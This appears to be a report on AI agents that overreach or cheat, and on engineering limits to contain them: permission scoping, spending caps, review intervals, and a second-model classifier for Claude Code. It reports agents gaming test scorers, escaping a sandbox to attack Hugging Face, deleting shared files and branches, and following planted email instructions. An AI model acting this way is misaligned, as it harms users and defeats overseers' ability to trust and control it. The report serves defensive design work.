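The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models, and each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Small differences between scores mean little,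 because the uncertainty range for one model that scored 4.1% is 1.2% to 7.8%.

The two failures overlap, because Gray Swan counts crossing a forbidden boundary as one form of cheating. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. But a model's score on one test does not predict its score on the other. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most often of the 20 models, yet GLM 5.3 overreached more often than Gemini in all four of AuthorizationBench's matched conditions. A company choosing a model for its invoice agent would need to check both scores.

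Cheating can also lead an agent to exceed its limits. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. About 1,200 of the agents had been using an unapproved message board to look for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found cheating in all of the institute's capability tests.

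### Training models to respect their scope

Developers try to train models to stay within their authority. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, tells them to keep to an agreed scope of autonomy, limit side effects and check with the user when a step might go beyond what was agreed. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says good professional conduct includes staying within what one has been asked and authorized to do. It also says the best time to pause and ask a person to confirm is usually just before a destructive action.

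Some evidence suggests that targeted training helps. OpenAI found that its coding models were more likely to destroy work when a user edited files during the task. It trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model from late 2025, with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for preserving those edits. On OpenAI's own test, the model avoided destructive actions more often than its predecessors. This skill is narrow, so a model that has learned to preserve a user's edits may still read mail it isn't authorized to read.

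Cheating rates have also fallen between some generations of models. Faisal reports that in Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Better training is a plausible cause, but the two models probably differ in other ways too. The result also concerns cheating more than overreach.

There is less evidence about overreach itself. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than most in AuthorizationBench, but it overreached in 13.5% to 18.9% of runs, depending on the harness. Zhang and colleagues suggest that current training may teach models to avoid harmful results more than to respect a user's authority. Their comparison supports this only weakly, because the models overreached at similar rates whether or not the action was directly harmful. Researchers would have to test the same model with and without the training to measure its effect, and neither benchmark does that.

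An instruction is still worth giving, since it takes almost no effort to write and agents follow it most of the time. Whether it is enough depends on how much harm a breach would do. A clerk loses a few minutes if the invoice agent ignores a request to keep its ledger notes short, but the company could lose £80,000 if the agent breaks the rule about bank details even once. That rule therefore also needs software that blocks the change.

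## Specifying an operating envelope

Each limit in an operating envelope has to be a condition that software can test against the details of a tool call, the totals so far and the time. A program can block a change to a supplier's bank details only if it can recognise one, and it cannot enforce an instruction such as "be careful with large payments" because nothing in a tool call shows whether the agent was careful. Each limit also needs a consequence, such as refusing the call or holding it for a clerk.

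### Limits that software can check

The limit on actions works best as a list of what the agent may do, with everything else forbidden. A list of banned actions fails as soon as somebody adds a tool and forgets to ban it. Permissions often need to be narrower than the tools. If a single tool edits every field in a supplier's record, permission to "update suppliers" covers the bank details as well as the phone number, so the company should split the tool or list the fields the agent may edit.

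Data limits cover what the agent may read. The invoice agent needs the invoice inbox, the purchase orders and the ledger, but not a manager's mailbox. Target limits cover the people, accounts and records that its actions may affect. A limit such as "suppliers on the approved list whose bank details have not changed in the past ten working days" can be tested, while "known suppliers" is too vague. The ten days give the company time to confirm a change of bank details before it pays the new account.

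To set a size limit, the company has to decide what counts as one action. If a payment tool accepts batches, a cap of £5,000 per call is much stricter than a cap of £5,000 per payment. A cumulative limit needs a period as well as an amount, because a limit of £120,000 per run does little to restrict total payments if the agent can start a new run at any time.

Rate limits give people time to step in. If the invoice agent can schedule a payment every second, it will finish all 50 before a clerk reads the first alert. At one payment every three minutes, the batch takes two and a half hours, and a clerk who needs half an hour to respond has about ten payments to revoke. A cap of 20 payments an hour allows the same average rate but protects less, because the agent could make all 20 in the first minute.

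Limits on steps and time stop runs that have gone wrong without anyone noticing. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives a formula for the largest safe number of steps. In its simplest form, where each step has the same chance h of a serious event and the company will accept a chance ε of one per run, the formula is:

K = ln(1 − ε) / ln(1 − h)

If h is 1 in 100,000 and the company will accept 0.25% per run, K is 250 calls. The result holds only if the hazard is constant and doesn't depend on the cap, so it would fail for an agent that became careless as it ran out of steps.

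The conditions of validity are the circumstances in which the company has evidence that the agent works: this model, this harness, this kind of invoice, and an order system that is online. When the provider replaces the model, the old test results no longer apply, so the permission should lapse until somebody repeats the tests.

A stop trigger ends a run before the run reaches any cap. Examples are three invoices in a row without a matching order, or a single attempt to change bank details. The company also has to define what stopping involves, because an agent that halts halfway through an invoice can leave a ledger entry for a payment that never went out. A complete rule would have the harness reverse the unfinished entry, schedule nothing more and send the owner a list of the remaining invoices.

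The owner is a named person who answers for the agent, receives its alerts and can switch it off. The permission ends on the expiry date unless the owner renews it. Without an expiry date, a permission can outlast the reason for it. In Tencent's coding agent, one of IMDA's published case studies, approval to edit files lasts for one session, but approval to run a type of command is permanent for that project or command.

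### Singapore's framework

Singapore launched its framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). IMDA published version 1.5 in May, after comments from more than 60 companies. The framework asks organisations to assess the risk of each use before they build the agent, based on factors such as the agent's action space, the reversibility of its actions and its autonomy. They should then reduce that risk through the design.

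The framework recommends limiting the action space through least privilege. For example, a coding assistant that already has the current software documentation may not need to search the web. Each permission should last for a set time or session, and the agent should not be able to transfer it. No one should be able to grant the agent more authority than they have themselves.

Under the framework, an agent should follow a written procedure where one exists, instead of planning every step itself, to limit its autonomy. Irreversible and high-stakes actions need a person's approval, and so does unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. If the approver is unreachable, or nobody has set a policy for a new kind of action, the default is to refuse. Organisations should also be able to take a faulty agent offline, and should run risky work such as code execution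 in an isolated environment.

Two of the case studies show such limits in use. Dayos, which automates office work, rated each type of request to its IT helpdesk by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. Based on these ratings, the agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but needs an engineer's approval to fix it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

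Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly cycle, the human resources director issues a permission that lists the employee records the agent may use, limits expense claims and caps the total bank transfer. The cap is the sum of base salaries plus a margin, so it would also catch a small error repeated across many salaries.

Neither case study reports error or incident rates, so they show how companies write limits but not how much harm the limits prevent. Dayos's ratings are also open to question. It classes access requests as fully reversible, but while an administrator can remove access quickly, nobody can undo what the wrong person has already read or copied.

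### Sorting the agent's actions

To write an envelope, a company first lists every action that the agent's tools make possible, including those it doesn't expect the agent to take. It then rates each action for severity, reach and reversibility, and chooses one of five treatments:

- Allow: the agent acts freely. This suits actions that change nothing.
- Allow and log: the agent acts, and somebody reviews the record later. This suits changes that are cheap to undo.
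- Delay: the action takes effect after a set time, during which people or software can cancel it. This suits actions with a deadline for undoing them.
- Ask: the action waits for a person's approval. This suits actions that are hard to undo and costly enough to justify a review.
- Never: the harness refuses. This suits actions that the agent doesn't need, or whose worst result the company could not bear.

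The company should rate what a tool can do, regardless of how it expects the agent to use the tool. It should also avoid averaging the ratings, for the same reason Liu and colleagues let a single high score decide an agent's tier. The table shows the result for the invoice agent.

| Action | Severity | Reach | Reversibility | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an email in the invoice inbox | None directly | One email | Nothing to undo | Allow |
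| Match an invoice to an order | Low | One invoice | Full until payment | Allow and log |
| Write to the ledger | Low | One entry | Full | Allow and log |
| Schedule a payment of up to £5,000 | Medium | One supplier | Full until the cut-off, then partial | Delay |
| Schedule a larger payment | High | One supplier | Full until the cut-off, then partial | Ask |
| Change a supplier's bank details | High | All later payments to that supplier | Full for the record, partial for the money | Never |

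*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends that software check the bans first, then the permissions, and send any action covered by neither to a person. This order prevents an over-broad permission from overriding a ban. The number of action categories is a compromise, because coarse ones block safe actions and very fine ones take a lot of work to maintain.

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of sorting in a simulation of 20-step runs. Every method had the same amount of computing for checks. When the checks went to the actions most likely to be wrong, 14.75% of runs included a seriously harmful mistake. Ranking actions by the chance of a mistake multiplied by its consequences reduced that to 5.82%. The CASEL method also accounted for the resources each check used and the burden of interrupting a person. Its rate was slightly higher,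 at 7.02%, but it required about 30% fewer approvals.

Reversibility made the biggest difference. CASEL tested reversible changes in an isolated copy and sent the most serious irreversible ones to a person for approval. When it could only double-check actions, the share of harmful runs rose to 15.53%. The simulation assumes that human approval removes 96% of mistakes, so it is useful for comparing ways to allocate checks, but not for measuring how well they work.

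### When to ask

Asking is worthwhile when the loss it prevents exceeds what it costs. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss that nobody could recover, r the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches, and c the cost of one review. Without a review, the expected loss is pL. With one, the company pays c and still expects to lose p(1 − r)L to the mistakes that the reviewer misses. The review therefore pays for itself when:

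p × r × L > c

For the invoice agent, p is 0.001. If a clerk catches 80% of wrong payments and each review costs £2, the agent should ask for review when the unrecoverable loss would exceed 2 / (0.001 × 0.8), or £2,500. If the company can recover half of a misdirected payment, the threshold is a payment of £5,000. Reviewing all 50 payments in an average run would cost £100 and prevent only £40 of expected loss.

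The threshold depends heavily on p, which differs between payments. Suppose 8% of invoices don't quite match their orders, and the agent gets 1% of those payments wrong but only 0.02% of the rest. The average is still about 0.1%, but the threshold is £500 for payments on mismatched invoices and £25,000 for the others. The company can adopt the £500 threshold at once, because the only risk is some unnecessary reviews. It should wait before adopting the £25,000 threshold, because in a year of 250 runs it would expect only two or three mistakes among the matching invoices, too few to be confident of the error rate.

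Under the rule, the agent should ask before making a change of bank details that could cost £80,000 if more than one such change in 32,000 would be wrong. A clerk would have to phone the supplier to confirm each change anyway, which is a simpler reason for the company to forbid the agent from making them at all.

Reviewers sometimes reject correct actions, and the cost of resolving those mistakes belongs on the right-hand side of the rule. If clerks wrongly hold 1% of good payments and each case costs £20 to resolve, the threshold rises from £2,500 to about £2,750 of unrecoverable loss. The rule also relies on averages, so a company that could not survive a particular loss should require review well below the threshold.

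The calculation changes if the other person takes over the work instead of checking it. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models an agent that can hand a task to a more senior one. When the work is nearly finished, handing it over is worthwhile only if the reduction in the chance of error, multiplied by the cost of an error, exceeds the cost of handing over. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time should therefore never hand a payment to a clerk who is right 99.8% of the time, though the clerk might be well worth having as a checker.

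*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the rule for a perfect reviewer, where r is 1, and tests whether language models follow it. Eight models predicted outcomes such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations, then chose whether to act or escalate. GPT-5-nano was equally likely to act or escalate when its accuracy was 91%, while the same threshold for GPT-5-mini was 53%. Neither model size nor family predicted the threshold, and the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the cases measured.

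The experiments used small or older models, but they also show what improves decisions about when to escalate. When the penalty for a mistake was four times that for an escalation, GPT-5-mini chose the option with the lower expected penalty 65% of the time. Giving it the penalties and more time to reason raised that to 87%. Another small model, trained on worked examples, made the right choice almost every time when the prompt included the relevant accuracy figure. Without that figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%.

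An organisation should therefore measure error rates itself and put the threshold in the harness. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, a fixed pause that applies however confident the agent is, from escalation, where the agent decides to stop. The invoice agent needs both. A £6,000 payment always triggers a checkpoint, but the agent also has to escalate unusual invoices, because fixed rules cannot anticipate them all.

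### How often to review reversible work

Approval for every step makes little sense when a clerk can redo the work cheaply, but an agent that continues for too long may build on a mistake. If a review costs c and takes place after every k calls, reviews cost c/k per call. Mistakes start at a rate of λ per call, and on average the agent makes about k/2 more calls before the next review. If each of those calls adds d to the cost of rework, mistakes cost λdk/2 per call. The total is:

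c/k + λdk/2

This is lowest when the two parts are equal, which happens when:

k = √(2c / (λd))

With a review cost of £2, an error rate of 0.001 and rework of £1 per further call, k is √4,000, or about 63 calls. For the invoice agent, that is a review after every 15 or 16 invoices. The exact number matters little, since the total cost is 6.3p per call at 63 calls, 7p at 40 or 100, and 11p at 20 or 200.

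Computer scientists use the same formula to decide how often a long calculation should save its state. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) credits Young with the original formula and Daly with a refinement that includes recovery time. In this setting, c is the time a save takes, 1/λ is the average time between failures, and each unit of lost time counts as one unit of rework. According to *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013), the formula is still a good approximation when errors go unnoticed for a while, as agents' mistakes often do.

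Engineers still rely on the formula to decide how often to save. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes training a language model on 504 graphics processors. The run failed about every 56 hours, and each save took 18 to 32 seconds. In one phase the team saved every 81.5 minutes, 1.4 times the interval the formula gives as best. Saving and lost work together took up 1.82% of the time, compared with a theoretical minimum of 1.72%.

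Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, adapt the formula to agents that must redo everything since the last successful check. Each mistake then means redoing a full interval instead of half of one, so the best spacing is shorter by a factor of √2, or about 45 calls in the example. They tested their version on GPT-6 Astra, which worked through 16-step chains of arithmetic and made a mistake at about 5% of steps. When a check took as much work as 1, 4 or 16 model calls, the formula predicted that, of the intervals tested, 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively would require the least total work. The measurements matched all three predictions.

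That experiment used a program that caught every mistake. A clerk who catches 80% of mistakes leaves the rest for later reviews, which lengthens the average delay from k/2 to 3k/4 and shortens the best interval in the invoice example to about 52 calls. A review can also take longer when there is more to read. Waiting saves only the time that is the same for every review, such as the time spent opening the files and remembering the task. If a clerk needs ten seconds per call and no time to get started, reviewing 60 calls together saves nothing, so it is better to check each call as it happens. Zhao and colleagues prove the same result for their version.

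The formula assumes a constant error rate. *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) adds that the time between failures must be long compared with the time it takes to save a checkpoint, and treats the result as a starting point for experiments. If the hazard rises, reviews should become more frequent. In the earlier example, the agent's hazard rises from 0.02% to 0.18% after 100 calls, so it would need no review before that point and one about every 47 calls after it.

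Other papers disagree about whether reviews should be evenly spaced, largely because they have different goals. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, consider an agent that doesn't fully know what its user wants and drifts further from it after each review. If later reviews also take more work because there is more to read, the gaps between reviews should never shrink as the task goes on, so most reviews come early. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) looks for the schedule that best identifies which step caused a fault, and finds that even spacing is best when all steps are alike. Even spacing suits the invoice agent because its 50th invoice is much like its first, but an agent that drafts a contract would benefit more from early reviews.

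*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) gives each step its own error rate and review time, and calculates the schedule of checks that saves the user the most time. In a study where 48 people supervised simulated agents, this schedule cut the time per task by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. The study didn't compare the calculated schedule with evenly spaced checks, so the benefit may come simply from checking before the end.

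Reviews at regular intervals don't work when the damage from an error can jump suddenly. A wrong match costs the company a little more with each further call, then much more once the cut-off passes and the company can no longer revoke the payment. A review every 63 calls might come just after the cut-off. The formula can set the spacing of reviews for reversible work, but if an irreversible step needs a review, the review must come immediately before it.

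### Sums and forbidden combinations

Fifty payments just under the £5,000 limit would still total almost £250,000. A cap on the number of payments would limit the total, but perhaps to far more than the company can afford.

Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated this problem with 50 purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and their company could tolerate $250,000 of exposure a day. When a price alert gave all the agents a reason to buy at once, every order passed its individual check, but the company's exposure exceeded the limit in all 300 simulations, reaching 2.4 times the limit on average. Refusing any order that would push the running total over the limit kept exposure within it in all 300 simulations, but only 14% of the orders prompted by the alert went through.

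The simulation also shows that a total has to count each commitment before it happens. A circuit breaker that halted the agents once losses reached the limit let exposure rise to 2.2 times the limit when loss reports arrived late. The invoice agent's harness should therefore add each payment to the total when the agent requests it and subtract any payment that is later revoked.

Cumulative limits also catch order splitting, where an agent or an attacker divides one large payment into several small ones. In Mohammadi's simulation, limits on single orders let through all of a $1.5 million transfer in small pieces, while a limit on the running total let through $459,000. The invoice company can cap unapproved payments to each supplier at £5,000 a day. Payments split over several days would still pass, so the company also needs a rule that total payments against a purchase order never exceed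 the order's value.

A person's approval shouldn't simply raise the limit. Mohammadi proposes recording approved exceptions in a separate account, which leaves the ordinary limit unchanged and shows how much extra risk people have accepted. The weak point of this approach is deciding how much of the limit each action should use up. If the company assumes it can recover half of every wrong payment, a single fraud that affects many payments at once could make that assumption false.

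A cumulative limit is a poor way to decide which actions to check. In the CASEL simulation, Zhang and colleagues added a limit on the expected harm from all unchecked actions in a run. The share of harmful runs rose from 7.02% to 11.82% with the same amount of compute, because once a run reached the limit, the system used its checks on low-risk actions late in the run. This is compatible with Mohammadi's study, where the limit blocked further exposure, because the CASEL limit only redirected checks. A company should therefore decide which actions need approval by the risk of each one, and set its cumulative limit high enough that ordinary daily activity never reaches it.

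Permitted actions can also combine to cause harm that no total measures. Suppose the company lets the invoice agent read every supplier's prices and email suppliers about queries. Each permission is reasonable, but together they allow the agent to tell one supplier what another charges. *G-CARB* (2026) therefore evaluates harm over the whole run. To detect a leak, it checks whether an outgoing message contains private data that the agent read earlier.

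*G-CARB* also proves that an average over steps can hide this kind of harm. If a company tolerates harm in 1% of steps, a run of 100 harmless steps followed by one leak would pass. So would 1,000 such runs, even though each contained a leak. The envelope needs rules that depend on what has already happened in the run. For example, after the agent has opened one supplier's price list, the harness could block it from emailing any other supplier until the next run.

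### The invoice agent's envelope

The table lists these limits. Its amounts are invented, as are the error rates they are based on. The agent has no tool for sending email outside the company, so it cannot leak prices that way.

| Dimension | Limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Read emails, match invoices, write and correct ledger entries, schedule payments | The harness refuses anything else |
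| Data | Invoice inbox, purchase orders, purchase ledger, approved supplier list | The harness refuses |
| Targets | Sterling invoices with an order on file, from approved suppliers whose bank details have not changed for ten working days | The invoice goes to a clerk |
| Size | £5,000 per payment, or £500 if the invoice differs from the order | The agent asks a clerk |
| Delay | Payment dates at least two working days ahead; software checks each payment against its order and supplier record before the cut-off | The harness refuses earlier dates, and a clerk revokes any payment that fails the check |
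| Cumulative, per supplier | £5,000 of unapproved payments a day | The agent asks a clerk |
| Cumulative, per order | The value of the purchase order | The harness refuses |
| Cumulative, overall | £120,000 of unapproved payments a day | Payments stop until the next day |
| Rate | One payment every three minutes | The agent waits |
| Steps and time | 250 tool calls and three hours per run | The run stops, and the owner gets a list of remaining invoices |
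| Review | A clerk checks matches and ledger entries after every 15 invoices | The agent waits for the result |
| Conditions | The model and harness versions that the company tested; order system online; a clerk available | No new payments until the condition holds again |
| Stop triggers | Three invoices in a row without an order; a ledger that doesn't balance; a second payment for the same invoice; any attempt to change bank details | The harness reverses the unfinished entry, schedules nothing more and alerts the owner |
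| Owner | The head of accounts payable, with a named deputy | No run starts if neither is available |
| Expiry | 90 days | Every payment needs approval until the owner renews the permission |

The overall limit leaves some room above the usual £100,000 a day. If every unapproved payment on the worst possible day went to the wrong account and the company recovered half the money, it would lose £60,000. Without the overall limit, 50 payments of just under £5,000 to different suppliers could cost it about £125,000.

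## Enforcing limits with permissions and automated review

An agent can break a limit that exists only in its instructions. The company therefore has to enforce each limit in its envelope with software that the model does not control and that sits between the model's request and the effect on the world.

### One payment from request to effect

Suppose the invoice agent requests a £1,800 supplier payment dated Friday. The table lists, in order, the points where a limit can apply to that request.

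| Where the limit acts | What it does to this payment | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Tools offered | The model can request a payment only if the harness has given it a payment tool | Tell a good payment from a bad one |
| Rule engine | A program compares the supplier, amount and date with written rules | Judge anything the rules leave out |
| Spending counter | The harness adds £1,800 to the day's total and refuses if that exceeds the cap | Notice a wrong payment within the cap |
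| Reviewer | A second model or a person judges whether the payment fits the task | Give the right answer every time |
| Credentials | The payment service accepts the call only if the agent's account may make payments | Prevent mistakes within what the account may do |
| Sandbox | An isolated environment restricts the files and services that the tool's code can reach | Contain a payment that the service has accepted |
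| Delay | The payment waits until Friday, so the company can revoke it until Thursday evening | Help if nobody checks in time |

An agent with no tool for changing bank details cannot change them, unless another of its tools can do the same thing. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists giving an agent every available tool as a common mistake. Agents do not reliably choose a less powerful tool when it would be enough. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents used an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

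*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks for building agents and found that they control which tools an agent can use but do not, by default, check whether each call is authorized. For example, an invoice agent with access to a payment tool could pay any amount to anyone unless its developers added a check.

Credentials are a separate barrier because the payment service enforces them, regardless of what happens in the harness. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, points out that an agent cannot misuse a credential it doesn't have. Microsoft (2026) warns that an agent without its own managed identity and a narrow role may reach data it wasn't meant to access. But AWS notes that if every call runs under the agent's own account, other services cannot apply the limits of the person who assigned the task. A junior clerk could then use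 the agent to read contracts the clerk isn't allowed to open, so the harness also has to pass on that person's identity.

A spending counter needs a rule for calls that fail. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, a failed call still counts towards the quota and uses up any single-use approval. This is sensible for payments, which can go through even when the confirmation gets lost. But a series of genuine failures could use up the day's limit before the agent has paid anyone.

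When a call needs approval, the harness must also ensure that the approved call is the one that runs. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the tool name and every detail of the call, sends them to the approver, and later runs the saved version. If the model rewrote an invoice request after approval, it might change the amount. The agent can work on other invoices while it waits for approval.

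Sandboxes suit coding agents better than payment agents, because a coding agent can do much of its work on an isolated copy of the files. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because engineers have to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

### Turning a task into narrow permissions

Under least privilege, an agent that has to pay one supplier £1,800 should not have permission to pay anyone any amount. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies this principle to which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs a tool, the details of each call, the data returned and the authority given to a helper agent. Few users would write such narrow permissions for every task, so researchers have built systems that produce them automatically.

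*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write rules from the user's request before the agent starts. Each rule names a tool and the values it accepts, and a conventional program blocks any call that no rule allows. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out an emailed to-do list. The first rules allow only a search for that email. The list turns out to require reading recent emails and posting a summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes wider rules.

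A program called a solver then compares the new rules with the old ones. If A(P) is the set of calls that the old rules allow and A(P′) the set that the new rules allow, the change takes effect automatically only if:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Without approval, the new rules may allow only what the old ones allowed, so the wider rules in the example need approval. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, the rules can narrow without approval to allow messages only to that name. If an instruction hidden in an email then leads the model to propose sending the inbox to a stranger, the solver detects the wider permission and holds it.

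On two tests in which attackers plant instructions in what the agent reads, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% and from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as much ordinary work as before. The tests used GPT-4o, an older model, and automatically approved every request for wider rules, to represent a careless user. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval. On the first test, keeping the initial rules unchanged still reduced successful attacks to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules written before the agent had read anything an attacker could have altered.

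The results cover attacks, not overreach, which involves no attacker. A solver can show that permissions have not grown, but not that the original permissions were right. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) made this point about an earlier version of Progent, whose guarantees depended on correct and complete rules. If the first rules let the invoice agent change bank details, every later set could keep that permission without approval.

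*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the bundles of permissions that services such as Gmail and Slack already define for outside apps, rather than having a model write the rules. The agent submits a plan, a program calculates the smallest set of bundles that covers it, and the user approves any new ones. MiniScope keeps the user's credentials away from the agent and forwards only the calls that the approved bundles cover.

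This added 1–6% to task time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, people had to confirm 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. But the bundles are coarse. Permission to send Slack messages typically covers everyone in the workspace, and MiniScope doesn't evaluate calls within a bundle.

There may also be no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether its answer is unique. The invoice agent, for example, might be able to find a delivery note by searching either the whole inbox or the whole shared drive. Neither permission contains the other, so someone has to decide whether the company would rather expose the inbox or the drive.

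Permissions also widen when a product reuses an approval too broadly. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examined what three coding agents store when a user gives an approval that can be reused. OpenAI's Codex keeps the opening words of the command, Google's Gemini CLI keeps the command's basic name, and Goose keeps only the name of the tool. If the invoice agent stored approvals by tool name, a clerk who chose "always allow" for a £20 payment would also allow every later payment.

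*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents Conleash, a permission system that describes each call an agent makes by where its data comes from, where the result goes, how sensitive the data is and what the call does. When users approve a call, they choose how far the approval extends, for example to one file or to a whole folder. A later call goes ahead without a prompt only if it falls within that approval on all four counts. Users can also write rules in plain language that no approval overrides.

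In 984 partly artificial sequences of calls, Conleash allowed 98.3% of harmless calls and caught 99.4% of those that should have led to a prompt or a refusal. In 50 recorded sessions from six developers, it caught 278 of the 291 calls that crossed a boundary (95.5%), while ordinary "always allow" settings caught none.

Conleash still relies on a language model to describe each call before the fixed rules apply, and those descriptions vary. It made every decision correctly in 96% of sequences that used one service, but in only 83% of those that used several. It also cannot enforce a rule that depends on a distinction its vocabulary lacks. Li and colleagues give the example of a ban on inviting outsiders to meetings, which requires knowing which email addresses belong to the company.

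All these systems work better if the agent identifies the permissions it needs before requesting them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests authorizing limited exploration first and treating any wider permission as a separate request. For example, the invoice agent could read the whole batch and then submit one request to correct three named ledger entries.

### What fixed rules cannot judge

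Suppose a clerk asks the invoice agent to delete duplicate entries from the ledger. A rule can limit the agent to five deletions from this month's entries. But if the ledger shows two entries of £640 from the same supplier, somebody may have recorded one delivery twice, or the supplier may have made two deliveries. The rule treats both cases the same way, because the call to delete an entry is the same whether the entry is a duplicate or a real debt.

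*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests authorization in company settings. It includes pairs of tasks with the same instructions, tools and requester, but facts elsewhere in the company's records make the action authorized in one task and unauthorized in the other. A classifier that received only the starting information did no better than chance.

The request can also be ambiguous. In a case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a program. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A ban on deleting shared branches would have prevented this, but it would also have blocked the agent when a user did want them deleted.

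### Review by a second model

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a second model reviews actions instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the new default for individual and team plans in August. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), newer versions start in auto mode on every plan. Users can still choose a manual mode that asks before most actions, but they approve nearly all of these prompts.

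Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

- Tier 1 covers tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, and actions that the user has specifically allowed. These go ahead without review. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one to run any command.
- Tier 2 covers edits to files inside the project. These also go ahead without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control.
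- Tier 3 covers everything else, including most commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere. These go to the second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a one-word verdict, leaning towards blocking, though most actions pass and go ahead. If it flags an action, it examines the same information again, reasoning step by step before it decides. This saves compute because the slower second stage runs only on flagged actions.

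The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore cannot use its explanations to get an action approved, and instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or file cannot reach the classifier directly through tool results. However, the classifier may be unable to determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job by number, the classifier cannot check whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

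When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results to the classifier's input, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions, Anthropic's term for overreach. With tool calls alone, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. After three consecutive blocks, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user to step in. If no user is present, it ends the process.

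Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets through some actions that the first stage had rightly flagged. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated a vague or earlier approval as consent to a larger action. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Similarly, a clerk who tells the invoice agent to "sort out" a supplier's account has not agreed to new bank details.

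Suppose a reviewer with these error rates checked all 200 calls in an invoice run, and one call in 1,000 was overeager. An average run would contain 199.8 ordinary calls and 0.2 overeager ones. The reviewer would wrongly block about 0.8 ordinary calls per run (199.8 × 0.004) and miss 0.034 overeager ones (0.2 × 0.17), or about one every 29 runs. Without review, an average of one overeager call would go through every five runs.

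Over a year of 250 runs, the reviewer would reduce the overeager calls that take effect from about 50 to between eight and nine, but it would also make about 200 false blocks, nearly five for each overeager call it stops. That is acceptable if the agent can usually continue by another route. The stop after three blocks in a row would seldom interrupt ordinary work. Three consecutive false blocks would occur in about one run in 80,000 if they were independent, though they probably aren't, because an agent often tries something similar after a block.

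The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, or from one missed action in 53 runs to one in 17. The cases also came only from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they may leave out overreach that nobody noticed.

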